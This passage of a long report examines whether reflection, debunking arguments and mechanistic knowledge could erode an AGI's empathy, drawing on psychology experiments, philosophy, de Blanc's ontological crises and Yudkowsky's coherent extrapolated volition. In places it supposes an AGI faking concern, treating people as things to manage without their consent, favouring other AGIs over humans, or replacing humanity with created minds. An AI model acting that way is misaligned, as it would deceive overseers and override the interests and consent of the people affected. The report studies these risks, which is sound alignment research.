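Prinz prefers anger to empathy. In his reply to Bloom's essay, he argues that people need principles to identify injustice and outrage to make them act against it. He thinks outrage is more motivating than empathy and easier to insulate against bias. But whether outrage does good depends on the beliefs behind it. The killers Goldhagen describes believed their victims were a guilty and dangerous people, and outrage at imagined injustices presumably made killing easier.

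Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would also fail the critics' test, because it favors friends and depends on crude cues. An AGI built on it could examine itself and correctly conclude that the first two premises are true of its own kindness.

### Learning about the bias

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested what people do when they learn about the *identifiable-victim effect*, the tendency to give more to one specific victim than to many anonymous ones. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey and then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had statistics about millions of hungry Africans.

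Half the participants first read a short lesson. It told them that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, and that the public had sent over $700,000 to rescue "Baby Jessica", a Texan child who fell into a well. The average donations were:

| | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson halved what people gave to Rokia, and made no significant difference to what they gave in response to the statistics.

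Small and colleagues worried that participants had taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to specific victims. They repeated the study with 99 people, telling half that people react less to statistics, rather than that they react more to individuals, and the wording made no difference. In a third study, people gave $2.38 to Rokia when they saw only her description, but $1.43 when they also saw the statistics. In a fourth, people who had just worked through arithmetic problems gave her less than people who had answered questions about their feelings. None of these interventions increased giving to the statistical victims much.

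The lesson made people fairer, in that they treated the two kinds of victim almost identically, as the critics of empathy recommend. But giving $2.83 to both would have been just as consistent. If someone notices that she cares about one person but not about another in equal need, fairness requires her to treat them alike, which she can do by caring about both or about neither. An AGI that discovered the same inconsistency in itself would face the same choice.

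Small and colleagues think it is easier to care less than to care more, because an emotional reaction comes first and deliberation can discount it but has trouble producing a feeling that wasn't there. This fits Byrnes's picture fairly well. A thinker who knows that a pang of sympathy comes from a crude circuit can learn to ignore it, but knowing about the circuit won't make it respond to a famine statistic.

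The lesson had no significant effect on how upset or sympathetic participants said they were. But the correlation between their feelings and donations was 0.55 among those who saw Rokia without the lesson and 0.34 among those who saw her after it. Small and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive, but it may mean that people still felt sympathy and acted on it less. If that happened in an AGI, engineers who checked only whether the sympathy circuit still worked would find nothing wrong.

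These results support only limited conclusions. The participants had $5 at stake and had spent perhaps a minute on the lesson, and nobody had offered them an argument for giving more. Small and colleagues expect deliberation to increase generosity in some other cases, such as when the victims are foreigners who arouse little sympathy. They cite an experiment in which liberals were as willing to subsidize treatment for AIDS patients they considered blameworthy as for other patients, but only when the participants had enough attention free to think.

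The identifiable-victim effect is also less reliable than it once seemed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no advantage for appeals about one person. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations. They found no identifiable-victim effect, so there was nothing for a lesson about the bias to remove. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports five experiments in which identifying a victim strengthened people's feelings but did not increase their donations. So it is doubtful that learning about the bias usually makes people give less. These experiments cannot resolve the ambiguity in what fairness requires.

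### Whether deliberation makes people less cooperative

A larger set of experiments concerns the effects of thinking in general. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people are more generous when they decide quickly. In their public goods game, each of four players receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player therefore gets back only 50 cents of each dollar she contributes, although the group as a whole gains. Players told to decide within ten seconds contributed more than players who had to wait. The researchers inferred that most people's first impulse is to cooperate, and that reflection makes them more selfish.

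Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of these experiments for a joint report in 2017. About two-thirds of the players under time pressure missed the deadline. When the analysts left out everyone who broke the time limits, as the original researchers had, the hurried players contributed about 10 percentage points more. When they counted everyone, the difference was -0.37 points, effectively zero.

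The second analysis is the better test. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but discarding the slow players leaves only people who decide quickly, and they may be more generous no matter how much time they have. The first result therefore probably reflects who remained in the sample.

The later meta-analyses disagree less than they seem to. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies found that intuition increased cooperation in games where acting selfishly always earns a player more. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments with over 29,000 participants and found a smaller effect. They found no detectable effect after excluding six experiments in which researchers had encouraged participants to rely on emotion instead of reason.

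Some participants in those six experiments may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to be generous. Taken at face value, though, the pattern is moderately reassuring. More time to think doesn't seem to make people less kind, but deciding that their feelings are irrelevant may, and the lesson about Baby Jessica seems to have encouraged that too. A superhuman mind would do a vast amount of thinking, and these experiments give little reason to expect the amount alone to make it less kind. But they involved small sums and delays of a few seconds, so they can't rule that out.

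### Evolutionary debunking

Reflective people sometimes reject a feeling because of where it came from. Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) discusses two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would throw a switch to send it down a side track where it would kill one person. Far fewer would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans by Greene and his colleagues suggested that the thought of pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of throwing the switch.

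Singer thinks evolution explains the difference. Our ancestors lived in small groups in which people could hurt each other only at close range, so humans evolved a horror of close-up violence but no comparable horror of harming someone by throwing a switch. Singer concludes that the difference is an accident of history and that we should give it no moral weight.

One can apply the same reasoning to empathy:

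1. Ancestors who cared most about their children, relatives and allies left more descendants.
2. Natural selection would have favored such caring whether or not those people really mattered more.
3. So the strong feeling that they matter more is no evidence that they do.
4. If nothing else supports the belief, we should give it up.

The argument applies to more than partiality. It works just as well if we replace "mattered more" in the second step with "mattered at all", because evolution also explains why humans care about anybody. The philosopher Guy Kahane made a general version of this objection in 2011, arguing that people who use evolutionary debunking against the moral beliefs they dislike have trouble stopping it from reaching the ones they want to keep.

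Singer developed a reply with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in 2012. Equal concern for all strangers would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so natural selection can't easily explain why anyone believes in it. They think people arrive at it by reasoning, as they do at advanced mathematics, with brains that evolved for other purposes.

This is only half convincing, because equal concern combines the claim that no person's suffering counts for more than another's with the claim that suffering is bad in the first place. Reasoning may well lead to the first claim, but belief in the second has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that didn't mind being injured tended to die. A mind that kept the first claim and rejected the second as a product of evolution would be perfectly impartial and care about nobody. Singer can answer that we know from our own experience that pain is bad,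 but whether an AGI would know this depends on whether it had anything like pain.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) takes the argument further and reaches a different conclusion. Street argues against moral realism, here the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has heavily shaped what humans value. A realist must then explain how those evolved attitudes relate to the independent moral truths, and Street offers two options.

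If there is no relation, our attitudes could have ended up near the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence, so we should probably assume that most of our values are mistaken. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that selection favored people who perceived moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because attitudes such as wanting one's children to survive led directly to more surviving children, so their truth adds nothing to the explanation of why selection favored them.

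Street rejects realism about value. She holds that things are valuable because creatures like us value them, and on that view the evolutionary origin of compassion is no objection to it. A realist might therefore lose confidence in her compassion after learning how it evolved, while someone who agreed with Street could accept the same facts and remain as confident as before.

An AGI with human social instincts would face an even simpler version of the argument. It would presumably learn that programmers had made it kind because they wanted to be safe, and that they would have done so whether or not people deserved kindness. It therefore couldn't treat its affection for humans as evidence that humans matter. This would be dangerous if its affection depended on believing that they do, but much less dangerous if it simply wanted people to do well and had never believed it was objectively obliged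 to.

### Hume and the need for a motive

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People can use reason to learn the facts and to work out how to get what they want, but they must already want something. He said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

If Hume was right, an argument cannot create compassion in a mind that has no desire for it, or remove compassion unless another motive makes the mind dissatisfied with it. Bloom criticizes empathy because he wants a kinder world, so his criticism was unlikely to make him indifferent to others. Byrnes's account of moral reasoning is Humean in this respect, since it attributes an argument's appeal largely to innate drives. Some philosophers reject Hume's view and think that recognizing a reason to help can be enough to motivate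 a rational being.

In his reply to Bloom's essay, Singer points to effective altruists, who donate a large share of their income to the charities they think do the most good. He has the impression that they are not especially empathetic and are moved more by numbers than by feelings. Rachel Maley, a pianist in Chicago, wrote that numbers had turned her into an altruist when she learned that the money she spent on an expensive gym membership could cure blindness.

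Maley's story is almost the reverse of the Rokia experiment, since thinking about numbers made her more generous. But she says that sentimentalism had governed her charitable choices until then, so she was already giving, and the numbers seem to have redirected an existing wish to help. Singer is also describing people whom such arguments persuaded, which leaves out those who heard the same arguments and were unmoved.

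In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested Singer's impression by comparing 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 people from the general population. The effective altruists reported giving about 15.5 percent of their income to charity, the organ donors 10.5 percent and the others under 4 percent.

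Singer was partly right. Effective altruists scored higher than the general population on three of five measures of reasoning and were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. They didn't differ significantly on the other measures of empathy. The organ donors, who had arguably made a greater sacrifice for strangers, scored higher than average on concern for others.

Within the groups, Law and colleagues found that people with higher empathy scores often made more impartial choices, including among effective altruists. Higher empathy was never significantly associated with less generous choices. Better reasoners usually made more impartial choices too, but among both effective altruists and ordinary people, they reported giving away a smaller share of their income. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may sometimes draw people's attention to what giving costs them.

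These are correlations, so they can't show that empathy made anyone generous. They also weaken Bloom's argument less than the paper's title implies. The empathy score combined concern for others, low psychopathy and ease in identifying one's own feelings. Hardly any of that involves feeling another person's pain, and Bloom could accept most of it as evidence for compassion.

Experiments that try to change behavior give the impartial view less support. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) pooled earlier research on how a charity's effectiveness relates to donations. When researchers measured effectiveness, its correlation with giving was 0.42, but when they manipulated it, the correlation was 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists, but "they give like empathic ones". Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025)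 write in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* that the evidence is inconclusive on whether rational appeals change moral behavior.

Losing empathy can also be mistaken for becoming impartial. Philosophers associate willingness to kill one person to save five with utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good, counting everyone equally. Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who favor such sacrifices care more about everyone. People who favored them tended to score higher on psychopathic traits and to be more tolerant of unethical behavior in business. They also gave less to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole, and were no more likely than others to think that the rich should help distant strangers.

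Someone can thus approve of pushing the large man because the five matter so much, or because killing him doesn't bother them. An AGI that reasoned its way out of sympathy might give the same answers to trolley problems as one with unlimited concern for everyone. Its willingness to make sacrifices itself would be a better test, though a clever enough AGI could presumably fake that too.

### Verdicts open to a reflective mind

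A mind that accepted the evidence against empathy could still keep it by rejecting the premise that closeness and similarity don't matter. Many thoughtful people reject that premise, at least for friends and family. HuffPost's *The Case Against the Case Against Empathy* makes fun of Bloom for trusting reason as though it were flawless, and Edwards's defense of hell shows how badly reason can go wrong without pity to check it. But the same choice would be worrying in an AGI, which may resemble other AGIs far more than it resembles people. If it kept a human bias toward the similar, it might treat humans as distant strangers.

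It could instead try to correct empathy by taking what Hume called a "general point of view". He noticed that we feel less sympathy for people in China than in England but approve of the same virtues in both. Prinz objects that people rarely manage this, and that empathy probably stops them. There is some evidence that small corrections work. In "unit asking", fundraisers ask donors what they would give to one child before asking what they would give to a group. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that this raised donations in four studies, and that versions of it made people more sensitive to numbers. Unlike the lesson about Baby Jessica, it seems to raise concern for the many toward concern for the one. An AGI could presumably do this far more thoroughly than a fundraiser, if it wanted to raise the lesser concern rather than lower the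 greater one.

Singer and Bloom roughly recommend replacing empathy with impartial concern. This would protect humans from the AGI's bias toward its own kind, but it would not guarantee them a good outcome. An AGI that gave weight to the number of minds affected might decide that eight billion people matter little compared with the trillions of happy minds it could create in their place. Byrnes has much the same fear about Sympathy Reward without a counterweight. The partiality that the critics want to remove is also part of why most people don't find such a trade attractive.

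Finally, a mind could discard both empathy and compassion. The arguments from fairness and evolutionary debunking do not require this, but they do not rule it out, because a mind that cares about nobody treats everyone alike and holds no belief that evolution could discredit. If Hume was right, the mind would still need a motive to discard them. It might find sympathy painful, or it might have come to admire detachment. Bloom, Prinz and Singer show no sign of wanting to lose all concern for others, and each kept some motive for helping people. We would expect this if concern for others guided their reflection from the start. Their example is encouraging about minds that begin with plenty of concern and are proud of it, but it is only weak evidence about a mind in which other motives are stronger.

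## Clinicians and the effect of mechanistic explanation on care

A superhuman mind would probably understand people as mechanisms far better than anyone does now. It might trace a man's grief to particular cells and predict what he would say about it. Doctors and psychiatrists have a modest version of this knowledge and apply it to suffering people every day, so their feelings toward patients are some of the best evidence about how such knowledge affects care.

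Mechanistic knowledge could threaten care in two ways. Someone might conclude that people don't deserve concern because they are only mechanisms, or she might still believe they deserve it but stop feeling it. Experiments on clinicians bear only on the second possibility, because they measure what clinicians feel, and whether a patient deserves concern doesn't depend on that. The first conclusion would need a separate argument, since learning which nerve fibers carry the pain of a broken leg, for example, gives nobody a reason not to set the leg.

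### Biological explanations of mental illness

In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) had American psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians read about fictional patients. The patients had schizophrenia or social phobia in the first study, and depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder in the second. Each clinician read about two patients with each disorder, one whose symptoms were explained by a passage about genes and the brain, and one whose symptoms were explained by a passage about life history. The researchers varied which patient got which explanation so that differences between the patients would cancel out.

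The clinicians then rated, from 1 to 7, how well words such as "compassionate", "tender" and "moved" described their feelings. Both medical doctors and the other clinicians gave lower ratings when the explanation was biological. In a third study, every explanation mixed the two kinds of cause in a ratio of four to one, and ratings were still lower when the explanation was mostly biological.

Lebowitz and Ahn didn't publish standardized effect sizes, but one can calculate them from their test statistics. The average difference between a clinician's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, was about 0.5 in the first study (132 clinicians), 0.4 in the second (105) and 0.3 in the third (106). If the differences followed a bell curve, roughly 70 percent of clinicians in the first study and a little over 60 percent in the third felt less empathy for patients whose symptoms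 were explained biologically. The effect is moderate, and many clinicians presumably didn't show it.

The rating words describe compassion more than shared pain, so Bloom's advice to rely on compassion wouldn't avoid the problem. The two kinds of explanation generally caused about the same distress, which suggests that the life histories weren't simply more upsetting. But some of the histories included childhood trauma or bereavement, which are reasons to feel sorry for someone. Lebowitz and Ahn acknowledge that they can't tell whether the biological explanations reduced compassion or the life histories increased it. An AGI would presumably know both a person's biology and her history, so the third study is the closest match, and it found the smallest effect.

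Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments independently with clinicians, and only 13 to 17 percent of the clinicians invited took part. Related research is more extensive. Erlend Kvaale, Nick Haslam and William Gottdiener pooled 28 experiments in 2013 and found that biological explanations made people blame the mentally ill less, but also more pessimistic about recovery and somewhat more likely to think the mentally ill are dangerous. According to *Languaging psychopathology*, more recent evidence casts doubt even on the reduction in blame.

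Lebowitz and Ahn suggest two explanations for their result, and greater intelligence would have a different effect under each. Clinicians may feel less for someone they picture as a system of interacting parts, in which case more detailed knowledge might make them feel even less. Or a biological explanation may make patients seem like a different kind of person, with something permanently abnormal in their genes or brains. That would be partly a mistake, because healthy people's thoughts depend on genes and brains too. A mind that fully understood this would have no reason to single out the patients. The experiments didn't test which explanation is right.

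### Doctors and other people's pain

Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 15 doctors and 15 people of similar age and education who had no medical training. Everyone looked at pictures of hands, feet and mouths being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton swab. The untrained people's brains responded differently to the needle than to the swab after about a tenth of a second, and again after nearly 0.4 seconds. The doctors' brains showed no significant difference at either point. When later asked how much the needles hurt, the doctors gave an average rating of 3.3 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the untrained people.

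Because the first difference comes so early, Decety and colleagues think the doctors barely had the usual reaction, rather than having it and then calming themselves down. On a questionnaire about concern for others, however, the doctors scored 20.9 and the untrained people 21.3, a negligible difference. This roughly matches Bloom's recommendation to care about others without sharing their pain.

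The doctors' concern showed up only in their descriptions of themselves, which makes it less reassuring. Decety and colleagues also point out that doctors have seen a great many needles, so familiarity may have dulled their reactions. And 3.3 out of 10 may just be the more accurate rating for a pinprick. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* reports similarly ambiguous results for medical students. Senior students rated other people's pain lower than new students did, but the new students' ratings were unusually high, and the senior students' ratings were about the same as those of people with no medical education. Even so, activity in two brain regions that researchers associate with empathy tracked pain less closely in the senior students than in the untrained people. *Neuronal Correlates of Empathy*, a systematic review, describes many findings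 from brain-potential experiments on empathy as hard to reconcile because the experiments vary so much in their tasks and methods.

The best-known claim about medical training comes from Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues, who reported in 2009 that students at an American medical school became less empathetic in their third year. Their questionnaire scores stayed fairly steady for two years, then fell, and didn't recover before graduation. *Dehumanization in Medicine* (Haque and Waytz, 2012) accepts this finding and cites a review of 18 studies by Melanie Neumann and colleagues that found a similar decline among students and residents.

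Jerry Colliver and colleagues disputed the decline in students' empathy in 2010. They reexamined 11 studies and found that the average drop was very small. Low and changing response rates made even this drop doubtful. They also questioned whether students' ratings of their own empathy reveal much about how patients experience them.

Even if the decline is real, mechanistic knowledge probably isn't the main cause. Students learn most of their basic science in the first two years, when Hojat's scores hardly changed. The scores fell in the third year, when students start spending long days with sick people. Exhaustion and repeated exposure to suffering would explain that timing better than basic science would.

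### Useful and harmful detachment

Haque and Waytz define dehumanization as denying that someone has a human mind, able to feel and to make choices. They argue that medicine needs some of it. A doctor looking for the cause of a fever has to think about organs and molecules, and a surgeon who kept imagining the incision from the patient's side might operate badly. They cite research suggesting that the brain networks for understanding other people and for solving technical problems tend to suppress each other, so doing one well makes the other harder. Detachment also protects the doctor. In one study they describe, health workers who attributed more emotion to a dying patient reported more exhaustion and more disillusionment with their work.

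Haque and Waytz think such detachment is useful when it is brief and the task requires it. They see no medical benefit in other common practices, such as calling a patient by the name of her disease. They also worry about doctors' power. In another experiment, people who played a senior surgeon chose a more painful treatment for a patient than people who played a nurse or junior surgeon, and described the patient as colder and shallower. The players all had the same medical knowledge, so the difference came from the role. An AGI might have far more power over people than any surgeon.

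Small reminders that a patient is a person can apparently restore some concern. In 2008, Yehonatan Turner and Irith Hadas-Halpern attached photographs of patients' faces to their CT scans. Radiologists who saw the photographs wrote longer reports, expressed more empathy and, according to Haque and Waytz, made more accurate diagnoses. If that result holds up, seeing the patient as a person helped with diagnosis, which is evidence against the idea that doctors must trade empathy against technical skill. Clinicians also think less about mechanisms when they have a particular person in mind. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* reports that clinicians were more willing to call a disorder's symptoms biological when the description was abstract than when it concerned an individual patient.

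Detachment is useful mostly because of human limits. An AGI that could reason about molecules and the patient's fear at the same time wouldn't have to choose between them, and it needn't get tired. If its designers gave it Sympathy Reward, though, it would still have a motive to look away from that fear. A surgeon also has regular occasions to stop being detached, since the patient wakes up and asks how it went. An AGI that mostly encountered people as data might have few such occasions unless it wanted and arranged them, perhaps by adding something like the photograph to the scan.

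### Blame, helping and free will

Mechanistic explanations of behavior can also make people less harsh. Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who read a passage arguing against free will recommended roughly half as long a prison sentence for a fictional killer as people who read a neutral passage. In another study, articles about the neuroscience of behavior had a similar effect without mentioning free will, and in a third, students supported retribution less after taking a neuroscience class. Lebowitz and Ahn mention an earlier experiment in which trial judges gave a psychopath a shorter sentence when they had read a biological explanation of his condition. Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that their clinicians reacted differently because clinicians don't see assigning blame as part of their job, or because the fictional patients had done nothing wrong.

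In experiments reported in 2009, Roy Baumeister and colleagues found that people encouraged to doubt free will said they were less willing to help others. They were also more aggressive, giving a stranger who disliked spicy food more hot salsa to eat. The researchers' explanation was that restraining selfish impulses takes effort, and people who doubt they have a choice try less hard.

This claim hasn't held up well. Damien Crone and Neil Levy ran four studies with 921 people and found no association between believing in free will and behaving morally. Oliver Genschow and colleagues later did a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, most of them unpublished. Arguments against free will did weaken people's belief in it, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but after correcting for small samples and publication bias, the researchers found little evidence that this changed anything else. Shariff's finding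 about punishment is therefore in doubt as well. Genschow's group gave 87 professional judges texts against free will, which changed the judges' beliefs but not the sentences they imposed.

However, reading a few pages is a weak intervention. Someone whose belief in determinism rises slightly in a laboratory hasn't seriously adopted a mechanistic view of people. The null results are good evidence that newspaper articles on neuroscience won't make society collapse, but they are much weaker evidence about a mind that really thought of everyone that way all the time.

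A person can also be less inclined to punish someone without caring about him. In Shariff's first study, people with weaker belief in free will were less interested in retribution but no less willing to punish for practical reasons, such as deterrence. One can treat a criminal as a dangerous machine that needs containing, without hating him or taking much interest in what he thinks about it.

### Strawson's objective attitude

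In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher Peter Strawson called this way of seeing people the *objective attitude*. We take it when we see someone as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. Ordinarily we respond to others as participants in a relationship, with what Strawson called reactive attitudes. We resent an insult and feel grateful for a favor because we care what the other person meant by it. We take the objective attitude toward people with severe psychosis and, when we need a rest from the strain of involvement, sometimes toward anyone.

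Strawson says the objective attitude can include pity and even love, though not the love two adults feel for each other as equals. It excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and real argument, since one doesn't reason with a person one is only managing. Mechanistic explanation could therefore weaken blame without weakening pity. An AGI with this attitude toward people might look after them conscientiously, as a good vet looks after animals, and see no point in asking for their consent. That resembles Byrnes's worry about Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward.

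Strawson denied that learning a general truth about determinism would or should make us take this attitude toward everyone. He thought that when we do take it, our reason is always something particular about the person or the situation, such as a delusion. He also thought humans couldn't sustain it toward everyone, because we are too committed to ordinary relationships for a theory to change that. Giving them up would isolate us, and he doubted people could bear it. He was tempted to describe the tension between the two attitudes as one "between our humanity and our intelligence", but he thought this would misrepresent both.

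Strawson's claim that humans can't live in the objective attitude is about human psychology, so it need not apply to other kinds of minds. Whether it applied to a brain-like AGI would depend on which human drives its designers had copied. Someone who gets Approval Reward needs people whose opinion of her matters to her, and it is hard to care about the opinion of something one regards only as a mechanism. An AGI with this drive would therefore have some reason to remain in ordinary relationships. But it could have those relationships with other AGIs and take the objective attitude toward humans, just as a farmer can have friends and still take that attitude toward cattle.

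Ignorance also keeps people from taking the objective attitude. Nobody can predict what a friend will say from the state of her neurons, so we have to listen to her, but a superintelligence might not have to. Strawson's other argument holds up better here, because being able to predict someone in detail would make her consent easier to ignore but would be no reason to think it doesn't matter.

### Carrying an old concern into a new model

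So far the clinician, the judge and Strawson's reader have all kept the concept of a person. A mind that went through an ontological shift might lose it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or even clearly defined. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model, and it can't plan until it finds a replacement goal.

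De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. Suppose *U* gives the value of each state in the old model. A map, φ, takes each new state and assigns probabilities to the old states it might correspond to. The value of a new state *s* is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

V(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U(*o*), summing over the old states *o*.

The difficult part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on their labels, since the new model may have no label for what the agent cared about. He therefore looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make each model as close a substitute for the other as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the answer back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would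 using only the new model. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent's sensors will register. He measures the mismatches with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and uses a program to search for the maps that minimize the total.

He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the program matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

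A sick person is harder to translate from one model to another than a corridor is. For example, a medical AGI might start with a model that has two states for a patient, "in pain" with a value of −10 and "not in pain" with a value of 0. Each state lasts at least an hour in this model. A bedside monitor that detects cries and grimaces gives an alarm 90 percent of the time when the patient is in pain and 10 percent of the time when she isn't. The AGI then adopts a physical model that has no state called "pain", only the activity of certain nerve cells and the condition of the muscles. In one state of the new model, the patient's pain pathways are active but she is paralyzed by a drug that will wear off within the hour.

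A simplified version of de Blanc's method would match each physical state to whatever mixture of the old states best predicts the alarm, both now and an hour from now:

| Physical state | Alarm now | Alarm in an hour | Share matched to "in pain" | Inherited value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain pathways active, muscles working | 90% | 90% | 1 | −10 |
| Pain pathways active, muscles paralyzed for now | 10% | 90% | 0.5 | −5 |
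| Pain pathways quiet | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The paralyzed patient fits neither of the old states. She looks like someone who isn't in pain and will soon look like someone who is, so the best compromise is to predict an alarm half the time. As a result, the AGI cares about her half as much as about the first patient. If the drug lasted until the pain was over and also erased her memory of it, the alarm would stay at 10 percent throughout, and the AGI would give her suffering no weight.

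Most people would say the paralyzed patient matters as much as the first one, because their idea of pain already includes pain that nobody can see. An AGI with an equally rich idea would do better than this one, but every concept has cases its owner never considered, and a superintelligence would probably find more of them. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it works only for a limited class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He also recommends studying how humans reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since they evidently manage to do it.

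People can keep an old concept alongside a new mechanistic explanation. A doctor who knows that water is a molecule still offers a thirsty patient water, and one who knows about pain pathways still asks where it hurts. A superintelligence might well keep the concept "person" because it is extremely useful for predicting what people will do. But the concept would then survive only as long as it was useful for prediction, and the superintelligence might eventually find something that predicts better.

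A brain-like AGI has another advantage over de Blanc's agent, at least in principle, because the cues that trigger its innate drives stay the same when its theories change. If a new way of thinking about people stopped triggering sympathy, meeting a crying child might trigger it again, and the AGI would learn to attach its concern to whatever concepts it now used for the child. De Blanc considers a similar approach, in which the agent's goal refers only to what it senses, but finds it unsatisfactory because the reward is a stand-in for what the designers wanted and the agent may try to manipulate it. Crude cues would also fail to trigger sympathy for the paralyzed patient, who doesn't cry. In Byrnes's account, a belief can trigger the drive without any cue, but only if the AGI's new concepts still connect to that drive. Byrnes also finds it hard to say when such a mind should stop letting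 new concepts revise its values.

None of this makes the paralyzed patient's pain matter less. An AGI that cared about her would want to test any translation of its concept of pain on cases like hers before relying on it. An AGI would have no reason to run that test if it had cared only about what counted as pain in its old model.

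## Coherent extrapolated volition and the claim that reflection improves values

So far, this report has presented reflection mostly as a threat to people's care for others. Many people expect instead that careful thought tends to improve values, and one early plan for a safe superintelligence depended on that assumption.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people were in a better position to decide. He didn't want programmers to write moral principles into the machine, because they would get some wrong and might be unable to undo the mistakes.

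By "volition" Yudkowsky means what someone wants once we allow for their mistakes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, and a helpful friend who knew this wouldn't just hand him box A.

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of every living human, about six billion people at the time. Using a detailed model of each mind, it would predict what people would want if they:

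- knew more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes;
- thought faster and better;
- were more like the people they wish they were;
- had "grown up farther together", so that the prediction includes what they would learn from one another.

The moral outcome of extrapolation depends largely on people's wish to be better. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and invented the danger. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

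Wishes are "coherent" to the extent that many people would strongly share them and few would strongly oppose them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about, especially when the prediction concerned people very unlike us. For example, if our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Within two days he had doubts about building these rules into the first version of the system, but he left them in the paper with a note about his doubts.

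Where people's wishes diverged, the AI would leave their options open and wait for them to decide. If the predictions became too chaotic, it would ask a programmer for help or shut itself down. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense. He had some hope that it would, because more knowledge would remove disagreements that rest on factual errors. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

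Whatever people agreed on would only be a starting point. The system would mainly have to find out what kind of AI or other arrangement humanity would prefer instead, and then replace itself with that.

### The assumption about reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition is attractive only if people who knew more and thought better would want better things. Yudkowsky cites moral progress as evidence that they would. He points out that people still living when he wrote could remember when black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he expects our descendants to be similarly horrified by something that seems normal to us.

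But the same history makes the assumption hard to check. Programmers could look at the predicted future before letting the AI act, but Yudkowsky expects some part of any good future to horrify us. Most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and they might have vetoed the year 2000 if they had been shown it and given the choice. He still considers appointing a "Last Judge", an unusually tolerant person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

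Yudkowsky says that extrapolation looks for the best in human nature, but that he isn't sure about this. He imagines that only 20 percent of people are nice, or would become nice. The other 80 percent wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might accept a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds. He calls this "a real possibility", but refuses to prevent it by adding a bill of rights because he would expect to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. His impression is that most people wish they were better, but he admits that this is only intuition and worthless as an argument.

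People can also disapprove of their good feelings. Extrapolation saves Steve because Fred disapproves of his own hatred, but Huck Finn disapproved of his sympathy, and Himmler encouraged his officers to take pride in overcoming theirs. If the AI moved these people toward their ideals, it would remove their sympathy just as it removes Fred's hatred. More knowledge might correct their ideals first, so the result depends on whether the AI corrects beliefs before feelings, which Yudkowsky leaves open. His proposal protects against this better by including everyone, since the officers' victims and the rest of humanity would oppose the officers.

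### Ideal observers and advisors

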